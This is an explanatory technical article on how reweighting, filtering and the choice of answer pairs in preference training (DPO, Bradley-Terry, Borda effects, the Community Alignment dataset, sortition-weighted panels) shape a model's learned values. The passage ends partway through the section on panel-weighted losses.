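# How reweighting and pre-selection of preference feedback shape a model's values

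## How weights and filters change what a model learns from comparisons

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons, which are judgments that one answer to a prompt is better than another. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it trains on example answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify. The basic unit is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A person who marks the answers is called a rater, and a language model that does so is called a judge model. "Chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the other one. Lambert points out that both answers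 in a pair can be wrong and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

Developers rarely give equal weight to all the comparisons they collect. They throw out batches that look careless, count some raters more than others, keep only pairs with a clear winner, or reverse labels that they think are mistaken. Much of this is routine quality control. But some pairs concern matters on which people disagree for good reasons, and choosing which of those judgments count also means choosing whose view the model will express. The effect of such a choice depends partly on arithmetic, and it can be larger than one might expect.

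### From comparisons to a trained model

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Half of raters pick A when the gap is zero, about 70% when it is 0.85, and about 95% when it is 3.

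In the older, two-step method, developers first train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for each answer. Training adjusts these scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the model as it was before preference training. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model drift further.

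Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about this second step. If training succeeds completely, the probability π that the trained model gives to an answer y is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They turned the formula round, so that it gives the score in terms of the two probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The awkward constant Z is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training the language model on preference pairs with no separate reward model. For each pair, DPO computes a gap

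d = β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

and training minimizes the average of −ln σ(d). In words: the model should raise the probability of the chosen answer, relative to where it started, by more than that of the rejected one.

### The weighted loss

A weight w is a number that fixes how much one pair counts. It enters as a multiplier:

loss = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ ln σ(dᵢ)

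The sum runs over all N pairs. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. Replacing dᵢ with the reward model's score gap gives a weighted version of the older method's first step. A weight of 2 has the same effect as putting the pair in the dataset twice. A weight of 0 removes the pair's term from the sum, which is the same as dropping the pair from the dataset. *DataFlex* (2026), which describes software for choosing training data, credits earlier work by Zhao and colleagues with the general point that selection is reweighting with only 0 and 1 allowed as weights.

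Relabelling a pair, which means swapping its chosen and rejected answers, is a stronger intervention than removing it, because relabelling takes away a vote for one preference and also adds a vote for the opposite one.

DPO also weights each pair automatically. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it scales each pair's effect on the model by a factor σ(−d), which is one half for every pair at the start of training. The factor falls towards zero for pairs that the model already ranks correctly and rises towards one for pairs that it ranks the wrong way round. They also found that the language model could degenerate without this factor. Any weight a developer sets is multiplied by the factor, so pairs with equal weights do not have equal influence throughout training.

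Much weighting also happens without anyone setting explicit weights. Lambert describes early projects in which raters used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers then reduced the scale to a binary label, so a weak preference counted as much as a strong one. Pooling all the pairs also weights raters by how many pairs they label, so someone who labels a thousand has a hundred times the influence of someone who labels ten.

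### A hundred raters

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, A and B. Seventy prefer A and thirty prefer B, and the reference model gives both equal probability.

The loss is lowest when the A votes and the B votes push on the score gap equally in opposite directions. This happens at a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, where the formula predicts a 70% chance of A. Each of the seventy A votes then exerts a force of 0.3 (the built-in factor for a pair that the model mostly gets right), and each of the thirty B votes exerts a force of 0.7, so each side totals 21. The score gap therefore reflects the 70/30 split exactly.

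The problem arises when scores are turned into behaviour, because that step divides the gap between them by β. With β = 0.1, a model that minimizes the loss exactly has odds of A over B of (70/30)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The same calculation shows the effect of a developer's intervention.

| What the developer does | Effective votes, A to B | Fitted gap | Ideal odds at β = 0.1 | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
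| Nothing | 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 for A | 99.98% |
| Drops ten A votes | 60 to 30 | 0.69 | 1,024 to 1 for A | 99.9% |
| Relabels ten A votes | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 for A | 98.3% |
| Doubles the weight of B votes | 70 to 60 | 0.15 | 4.7 to 1 for A | 82% |
| Triples the weight of B votes | 70 to 90 | −0.25 | 12 to 1 for B | 7.5% |
| Drops all B votes | 70 to 0 | no finite value | A without limit | tends to 100% |

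Unlike the other rows, the last row has no B votes to oppose the seventy A votes. Widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further, so there is no finite optimum, and β no longer sets a stopping point. In practice, the size of the gap depends on when training stops. A developer who filters out the minority as noise therefore tilts the result and also removes from the data all information about how strong the majority was.

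The middle rows show how sensitive the result is to the weight. The classical method for imbalanced data weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. Here that gives the B votes a weight of 70/30, or 2.33, and produces an exact tie. For the trained model to answer A 70% of the time, in line with the raters, the weight would have to be 2.14. But on another question, where the raters split 60 to 40, giving the minority votes that same weight would make the ideal model favour the minority answer by roughly 35 to 1. A single weight for "the minority view" therefore cannot reproduce the raters' proportions across questions with different splits.

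### Preference collapse

The first row of the table is an example of what Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call preference collapse. The trained model exaggerates the majority view until the minority view almost disappears. Their own calculation agrees with the example, since with β at 0.1 and a reward model that puts A above 70%, the trained model puts A above 99%. They argue that the collapse happens even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, as it does here.

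A β of 0.1 is within the typical range, which *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives as 0.01 to 0.1. The paper proves the general rule for two answers: the ideal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 100, so a 1% increase in the relative weight of one side multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

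Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem more to the reference model than to β, and the example understates it by assuming a neutral reference model. When they drew random pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models, they found that the reference model's relative preference was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. One likely reason is length, since the probability of a text is a product over all its words and shrinks quickly as the text grows. Suppose the reference model favours B by 99 to 1. With β = 1, the trained model still favours B by about 42 to 1, though 70% of raters chose A. With β = 0.1, it favours A by about 48 to 1, far more than the raters' 70/30 split.

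Whether the exaggeration is a fault depends on why the thirty raters chose as they did. Rafailov and colleagues defend it by noting that even if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Slocum and colleagues concede that noise can also justify it. They trained on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. Siding heavily with the majority then cancels out mistakes, as a vote would. Xiao and colleagues add that real reward models overfit their data, so β may partly recalibrate them and distort less than the formula implies.

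These are fair points, but they only help where there is a right answer, or where the raters would agree on reflection. If thirty raters out of a hundred disagree with the majority about the best way to reduce income inequality, an example that Slocum and colleagues use, they are not making errors. The loss receives the same thirty labels whether the minority is mistaken or just outnumbered, so someone has to decide which it is from outside the data. Many weighting schemes are, in effect, rules for making that decision.

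Another approach leaves the weights alone and changes the penalty. Slocum and colleagues split it into two parts, one rewarding variety and the other closeness to the reference model. With the right setting, the ideal model reproduces the raters' proportions, apart from the influence of the reference model. But quality dropped as variety rose, so they got the best results partway to that setting. Xiao and colleagues derived a different penalty for the same purpose. In its pure form it ruined the prose of the smaller model, OPT-1.3B, so they applied it only to answers that the reference model considers reasonably probable. That version reduced their measure of mismatch between the trained model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, which still left most of the mismatch in place.

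### Prompts, answers and labels

The hundred raters all saw the same two answers, and the developer interfered only with their votes. Selection can start much earlier. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, answers)

Someone writes a prompt, a language model usually produces the answers, and a rater supplies the label. A filter, any rule that decides what enters training, can act on each of these three factors. If developers remove prompts about abortion, the trained model's behaviour on abortion will come from the reference model and whatever carries over from other topics. If they change the raters, the third factor, the label, changes even though every prompt and answer stays the same.

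Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the paired answers in a dataset differ in a way that can reveal it. They give the example of secular versus traditional values. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the labels cannot show which the raters prefer, no matter how many raters there are or how strongly they feel.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose each score is a sum of contributions from features of the answer, such as politeness or traditional values. A feature that both answers share adds the same amount to each score and cancels out, so the pair teaches the model nothing about that feature, whatever the pair's weight. Weights can amplify a preference that the answers allow raters to express, but they cannot create one, so the choice of answers limits what any later weighting can achieve.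 The distance between the answers also matters. On a contested question, the distance between the positions of the chosen and rejected answers is called the value gap.

Real datasets vary a lot in how much their paired answers differ in substance. PRISM contains conversations in which raters were asked to bring up their values, with answers sampled from 21 models. Movva and colleagues found that the paired answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Answers that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic won 14 percentage points less often. This preference concerns reticence and reveals little about which opinions the raters held. In Community Alignment, raters got the same instruction, but the answers came from a single model prompted to make them diverse, and they differ more in substance.

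Movva and colleagues use the term "expressed preferences" for what raters favour among the things a dataset can measure. These also vary between datasets. Reddit users preferred informal language and jokes, while the raters for HH-RLHF and PRISM marked both down. A developer who mixes such sources is setting weights, even if nobody describes the mixing ratio that way. These features correlate with the raters' choices but may not cause them. This matters less for training than it may seem, since a model can learn a correlate just as well as a cause.

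### When weights stop mattering

All this assumed that the same pair had labels favoring each response. If seventy raters vote for A and thirty for B, no model can fit every vote, so the weights determine the compromise. In many preference datasets, however, each pair has one label from one rater, and disagreement is spread across pairs that are similar but not identical. A large enough network can fit every one of those labels, and once it does, there is no compromise left for the weights to determine.

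Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with ordinary classifiers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class over the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs, but the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure pools nine networks for each weight, so the two are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the weights mattered more than the random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change the conclusion, because the networks fitted the flipped labels too.

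When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks' predictions shifted towards the other class, and upweighting the remaining examples did not shift them back. Dropping a pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but that can have a very different effect from a weight of 0.01, because a long enough training run eventually fits a pair with any positive weight but never one with zero weight. A filter may therefore have a lasting effect where the effect of a mild reweighting would fade with further training.

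*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained this result and narrowed its scope. It proved for simple linear models that, on data the model can separate perfectly, weights change only how fast training approaches its final solution. On the part of the data that the model cannot separate, the weights determine that solution. The example of the hundred raters belongs to this second case, since conflicting labels on the same pair are the clearest case of data that no model can separate.

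Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights lose their influence because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. Logistic losses fall off exponentially once the model classifies an example correctly, so in the long run only the hardest examples matter, and multiplying an exponential by a constant makes little difference. When they substituted a loss with a slower, polynomial tail, the weights regained their influence, and test accuracy rose by as much as 9% over the weighted standard loss. The DPO loss, −ln σ(d), is logistic, so the same argument applies to it.

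Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) give the most recent account in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions about equally well by step 70. In their mathematical model, training reaches the same end point with or without weights. Weighting changes the order in which the distinctions are learned, which helps a minority if training stops before the unweighted run would have caught up.

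Preference training probably does stop that early in most cases. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on recognizing paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than a hundred passes to stabilize. Xiao and colleagues stopped training their reward models early to avoid overfitting. Weights should therefore keep much of their effect in a training run of ordinary length. But none of these experiments on weighting used preference pairs, and most used small classifiers, so applying their results to modern language models is an inference. The results do suggest two things to check when a developer reports that a weighting scheme worked. One is whether raters gave conflicting labels to the same pairs, and the other is how long the training ran, since a scheme that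 does well after one pass might do nothing after fifty.

### What "values" means in the experiments

Researchers cannot read a model's values directly from its internals before and after a change of weights, so they test the model. They may ask it survey questions and record the probability of each option, or use a judge model to classify the positions in its free-form answers. In this sense, a model's learned values are the positions and priorities it shows in its answers, as measured by a stated test, and are always a proxy.

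The training signal is also a noisy proxy for what people want from an answer. Lambert's reason for collecting comparisons is that nobody can write down a formula for what people want. Movva and colleagues scored predictions of raters' choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model averaged 0.766 across their datasets, and a handful of features with plain-language descriptions reached 0.672. So a fair amount of what raters respond to has not yet been named, and some apparent values may be preferences for formatting such as bullet points.

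What a study finds can also depend on the test it uses. Slocum and colleagues imagine a population split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four ways to reduce income inequality, and a model that assigns 99% probability to the most popular one, a higher minimum wage. The model would almost never choose a minority view on a multiple-choice test, but it might still describe all four options if asked for an essay.

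## Choosing which answers people compare: the Community Alignment dataset

Developers usually produce the answers that raters compare by sampling them independently from a language model, which can leave raters choosing between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) examines what this practice leaves out. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, used their findings to build Community Alignment, a preference dataset with deliberately varied answers.

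### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

The researchers put together 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite from four answers. The researchers had chosen three of these by hand, so that two took opposite sides on some value and one was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

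About 70% of the prompts concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. A person's score on each dimension was the average for the answers they chose.

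Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. A judge model based on GPT-4o scored every answer on the same scale by comparing it with the balanced answer that people had seen. The judge was right on 80% to 91% of the hand-labelled answers, depending on the language and the dimension.

In every country, people's scores were centred near "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. When the models answered in English, their scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. They call this clustering of models an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many separate models produce the same kind of outcome. The clustering was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards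 traditional and survival answers. People's scores differed little between countries, so nearly all the disagreement was among people in the same country.

The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks because the main analysis leaves out choices of the default Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. One reason to exclude them is that the default usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. When Zhang and colleagues include these choices, the scores shift towards self-expression, though many people in each country remain on the survival side. But excluding them leaves very few choices per person. Someone who saw 20 prompts would have about 14 that concerned these two dimensions, and an American who picked the default at the average rate would have five or six choices left, or roughly three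 per dimension. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, whereas each model's score is an average over all the prompts, so some of the difference in spread between people and models is probably noise.

### Why independent samples miss some preferences

Coverage is a better measure for data collection. It is the share of four-answer sets that contain at least one answer expressing a given value, and it doesn't depend on the human scores. With independent sampling, average coverage across the models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values.

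Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model gives a religious answer 4% of the time, a set of four independent samples has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. In the other 85% of sets, all four answers are secular, so a rater who wants a religious answer has to choose among secular ones and their preference can't be measured.

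Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and the range of values its answers cover. More random wording can express the same position. Sampling from many models fails for a similar reason if they all favor the same values.

Drawing many more samples would help, because when 4% of answers are religious, a pool of 100 contains at least one about 98% of the time. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) proposed a method like this, in which developers generate a large pool and pick a few varied, good answers from it before paying raters. The method still needs a measure of variety that picks up differences in values as well as wording.

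### Asking one model for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler remedy. They ask a single model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither.

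To see whether this helps a model learn, they took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM and built three versions of the dataset. One had four independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, one had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one had four answers that Llama wrote together under the diversity instruction. A GPT-4o judge labelled all three versions according to a target value, for example by marking the most traditional answer in each set as chosen. The researchers then trained models on each version and measured how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

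| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models (PRISM) | One model, diverse values requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The same judge labelled the answers in every column, so the differences between columns come from the answers. The labelling rule partly explains how. When the judge saw no difference in values between the top answers, the researchers arbitrarily marked one of them as chosen. If the answers in a set are nearly identical, the label is therefore close to random, and DPO has nothing consistent to learn from.

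The other training methods mostly showed the same pattern, though some gains were small. Supervised fine-tuning of the 70B model towards secular-rational values reached only 55.3%. The exception came when the researchers showed the 8B model ten examples of survival answers instead of training it. The model then did worse with the diverse set (42.8%) than with PRISM's (49.4%).

In the middle column, PRISM's 21 models produced somewhat better material for traditional and survival values than one model did, but far worse material than one model told to vary its values. This suggests that using more models does not necessarily add much variety, which fits Movva and colleagues' finding that PRISM's answers differ little in substance. An unintended result in Zhang and colleagues' experiments fits too. When they used reinforcement learning to push models towards traditional or survival values with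 independently sampled answers, the models tended to collapse into refusals. With PRISM's answers and a weak penalty for drifting, the models replied "no" to almost everything. The researchers had to strengthen the penalty to get usable models.

GPT-4o both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn a consistent preference from varied answers. Real people also care about length and clarity, and the experiment does not show that their votes would teach a model the same thing. Zhang and colleagues describe the positive result as weaker than the negative one, because they tested only two dimensions of value.

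### The dataset and an outside test

Community Alignment applies the method with human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can use the dataset to study disagreement, which isn't possible with most preference datasets. In the first turn of each conversation, three answers were generated with the diversity instruction and the fourth is Llama's default. Later turns use four diverse answers.

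The prompts were also filtered, because the instructions for generating the ready-made ones excluded politics, physical health, human rights and some other subjects. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, and the guidelines encouraged them to discuss what mattered to them. But the prompts with many raters, which are the most useful for studying disagreement, largely avoid the subjects on which people disagree most openly.

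In an independent test, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026, *PLURAL*) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Community Alignment with DPO and compared its answers on 900 dilemmas with national profiles from GLOBE, a study of cultural values among middle managers. The model moved moderately closer to India's profile and no closer to Brazil's. This may be because most disagreement lies within countries, as in the original survey, so the votes from one country contain little that is specific to it.

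Their own dataset controls the answers more tightly. For each of 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries, language models wrote a scenario, a chosen answer that fits the person's stated values and a rejected answer that takes a contrasting stance, so every pair has a value gap. Training on these pairs cut the distance to the national profile by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). The results from human evaluators were weaker. Evaluators in India found the resulting model more typical of their country's values than the one trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time, but in Brazil the figure was 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

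Even so, Agarwal and colleagues found that the models they trained for different countries with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. A large value gap lets a model learn a preference, but DPO may still shrink the differences between countries.

### How an extra answer can change the winner

The choice of answers can determine which preference wins, as well as whether a preference shows up at all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when developers pool comparisons from people who disagree, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote in head-to-head comparisons with the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters see every pair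 of answers equally often.

Suppose 100 raters compare a secular answer A with a religious answer B to the user who is struggling with a loss. Sixty prefer A and forty prefer B, so A wins. Now suppose they also compare C, a clumsier religious answer. The sixty secular raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty religious raters rank them B, C, A.

| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
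|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (religious) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (clumsy religious) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest average, because everyone prefers it to C. Yet no rater has changed their mind, and a majority still prefers A to either alternative. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts B's score about 0.31 above A's. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the ideal trained model goes from favouring A by 58 to 1 to favouring B over A by about 21 to 1. The developer caused this reversal by adding an answer that hardly anyone likes, without reweighting or relabelling any votes.

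*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of Borda-like rules, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's caution about the analogy with voting, since an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model's possible answers are practically endless and change during training. Real datasets also fall far short of comparing every pair equally often, so the Borda result is best read as describing the direction in which pooled training shifts a model.

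Borda counts also ignore how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training removes the information. The low-income minority then loses advice it depends on for the sake of a small convenience to the majority.

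### What the choice of pairs can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that users choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own utilities. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

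Some distortion is unavoidable. Let k be a number that says how sharply people's choices follow their utilities (the paper calls it β, but here that letter already stands for the penalty). If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers. If a user would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

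Standard preference training can do much worse because of how developers pick the pairs. Gölz and colleagues illustrate this with three answers. Most users love answer c, get a little use out of a and none out of b, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so a and b are rarely compared with each other. Both usually lose to c, but if the minority is the right size, b wins slightly more often than a, so the reward model scores b above a. This ranking matters because the reference model almost never produces c, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps c rare after training. Training therefore favors b over a, even though b is nearly useless to most people.

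In cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two answers in a pair also depend on each other, the distortion can have no upper limit. This matters for Community Alignment because negatively correlated sampling deliberately makes the answers depend on each other and includes many that the model would seldom give unprompted. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and nobody has shown that the dataset is one of them. Still, it suggests that developers who diversify the answers should think about how they use the votes.

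One option is Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. In the example of the grieving user, it would settle on A if it could choose any answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit, whichever pairs the developers sample, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

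That guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a group within it may still do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended it to groups that may overlap, provided that the system has access to each user's group memberships and can tailor its answers to them. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The number of comparisons their bound requires depends on how pairs are chosen. It grows in proportion to the number of answers if each pair contains one answer from the current model and one random alternative, but with the number of possible pairs if the pairs are purely random. For ten answers, the factor is 9 with the first method and 45 with the second.

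### Picking rare answers as the chosen ones

Developers can also select for variety after they have generated and scored the answers. Commonly, a reward model scores a pool of answers, and DPO trains on the best against the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the pair is selected. Answers whose scores fall within a set distance of the top form a high pool, and answers within the same distance of the bottom form a low pool. The most unusual answer in the high pool becomes the chosen one, and the most typical answer in the low pool becomes the rejected one. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that a judge model considers it different.

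The effect was large when Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, the model called more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers measured variety as the share of valid outputs with a unique value, averaged over the three attributes. It was 24% before training, 9% after DPO with freshly generated answers, and 54% after the diverse version. The paper's headline gain of "45.6%" is therefore in percentage points, and variety was more than six times as high as after ordinary DPO. Quality scores barely changed. Every valid output was equally good in this task, so the method drew both pools from the same answers and trained the model to prefer rare ones to common ones.

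Training on diverse pairs increased variety but lowered quality in a task where some answers are better than others. Asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, the model trained on diverse pairs produced 74.6% more variety than the DPO model, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. The researchers then had the untrained Llama write full paragraphs from the suggested words. At the same setting, stories based on the diverse-pair model's suggestions had 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's, and scored about 2% lower on quality. With the widest pools, the gain in distinct words rose to 30%, but the quality score fell below that of stories based on the untrained model's own suggestions.

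Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety in names and vocabulary, so their results are limited evidence about values, since an unusual answer may express an ordinary opinion in unusual words. An answer expressing a minority position can be chosen only if the reward model scores it highly enough to enter the high pool. If that model learned from raters who mostly disliked the position, selecting for rarity afterwards will not restore it.

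## Weighting raters to match a population: training on a citizens' panel

Varied answers let raters express more of their preferences, but the result still depends on who the raters are. Developers usually recruit whoever is available, and the early groups were small and unusual. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the published figures. Twenty-eight people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback for an early Anthropic dataset. OpenAI had 40 raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey about themselves, 22% came from the Philippines, 22% from Bangladesh and 17% from the United States.

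Pollsters correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, applies a similar idea to preference training, using the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. It tests two methods: training a model only on the ratings of one panel drawn by the lottery, and training on all raters, each weighted by their chance of being on the panel. Both did better than weighting everyone equally, and the single panel did so by a much wider margin. The two methods have the same objective on average, so the gap between their results needs an explanation.

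### The raters in PRISM

Weighting raters by demographic group requires knowing which groups they belong to. Most preference datasets don't record this, but PRISM does. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a platform for paid online research, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom went on to talk to language models. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived.

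Up to four models answered the first message in a conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest-rated answer then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. Researchers can turn these ratings into preference pairs. Four answers with different ratings make six pairs, and two answers make one.

Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and divided the remaining spots among world regions. The whole group is still far from typical of any country. About 65% are White, 59% have a university degree and 51% describe themselves as non-religious, whereas roughly three in ten American adults have no religious affiliation. Nearly all the text is in English.

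### How the lottery works

Sortition means choosing representatives by lot. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people meet to deliberate on a question of policy. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, and those who volunteer form a pool, which tends to contain too many graduates. The organizers then set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on how many panel members may have a given characteristic, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. Finally, a lottery picks a panel that meets all the quotas.

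Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten that must have five of each. Each graduate has a 5 in 80 chance of a seat, or 6.25%, and each non-graduate has a 5 in 20 chance, or 25%.

With quotas on several characteristics, many lotteries are possible, and some give people with particular combinations of traits almost no chance of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues examined an older algorithm that filled the seats one by one. In an assembly with 1,727 volunteers and 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but it gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In this assembly, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. LEXIMIN works out a set of valid panels and a probability for each before drawing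 one, so every volunteer's exact chance of a seat is known before the draw and can also serve as a weight.

### The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel

The Hard Panel method draws one panel, trains on its members' pairs and drops everyone else's. The Soft Panel method keeps the whole pool and weights each rater by their chance of a seat. Let Lᵢ be the average DPO loss over all of rater i's pairs, k the number of seats and πᵢ rater i's chance of getting one. Then

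Hard loss = (1/k) Σ Lᵢ, summed over the k panel members

Soft loss = (1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ, summed over all raters

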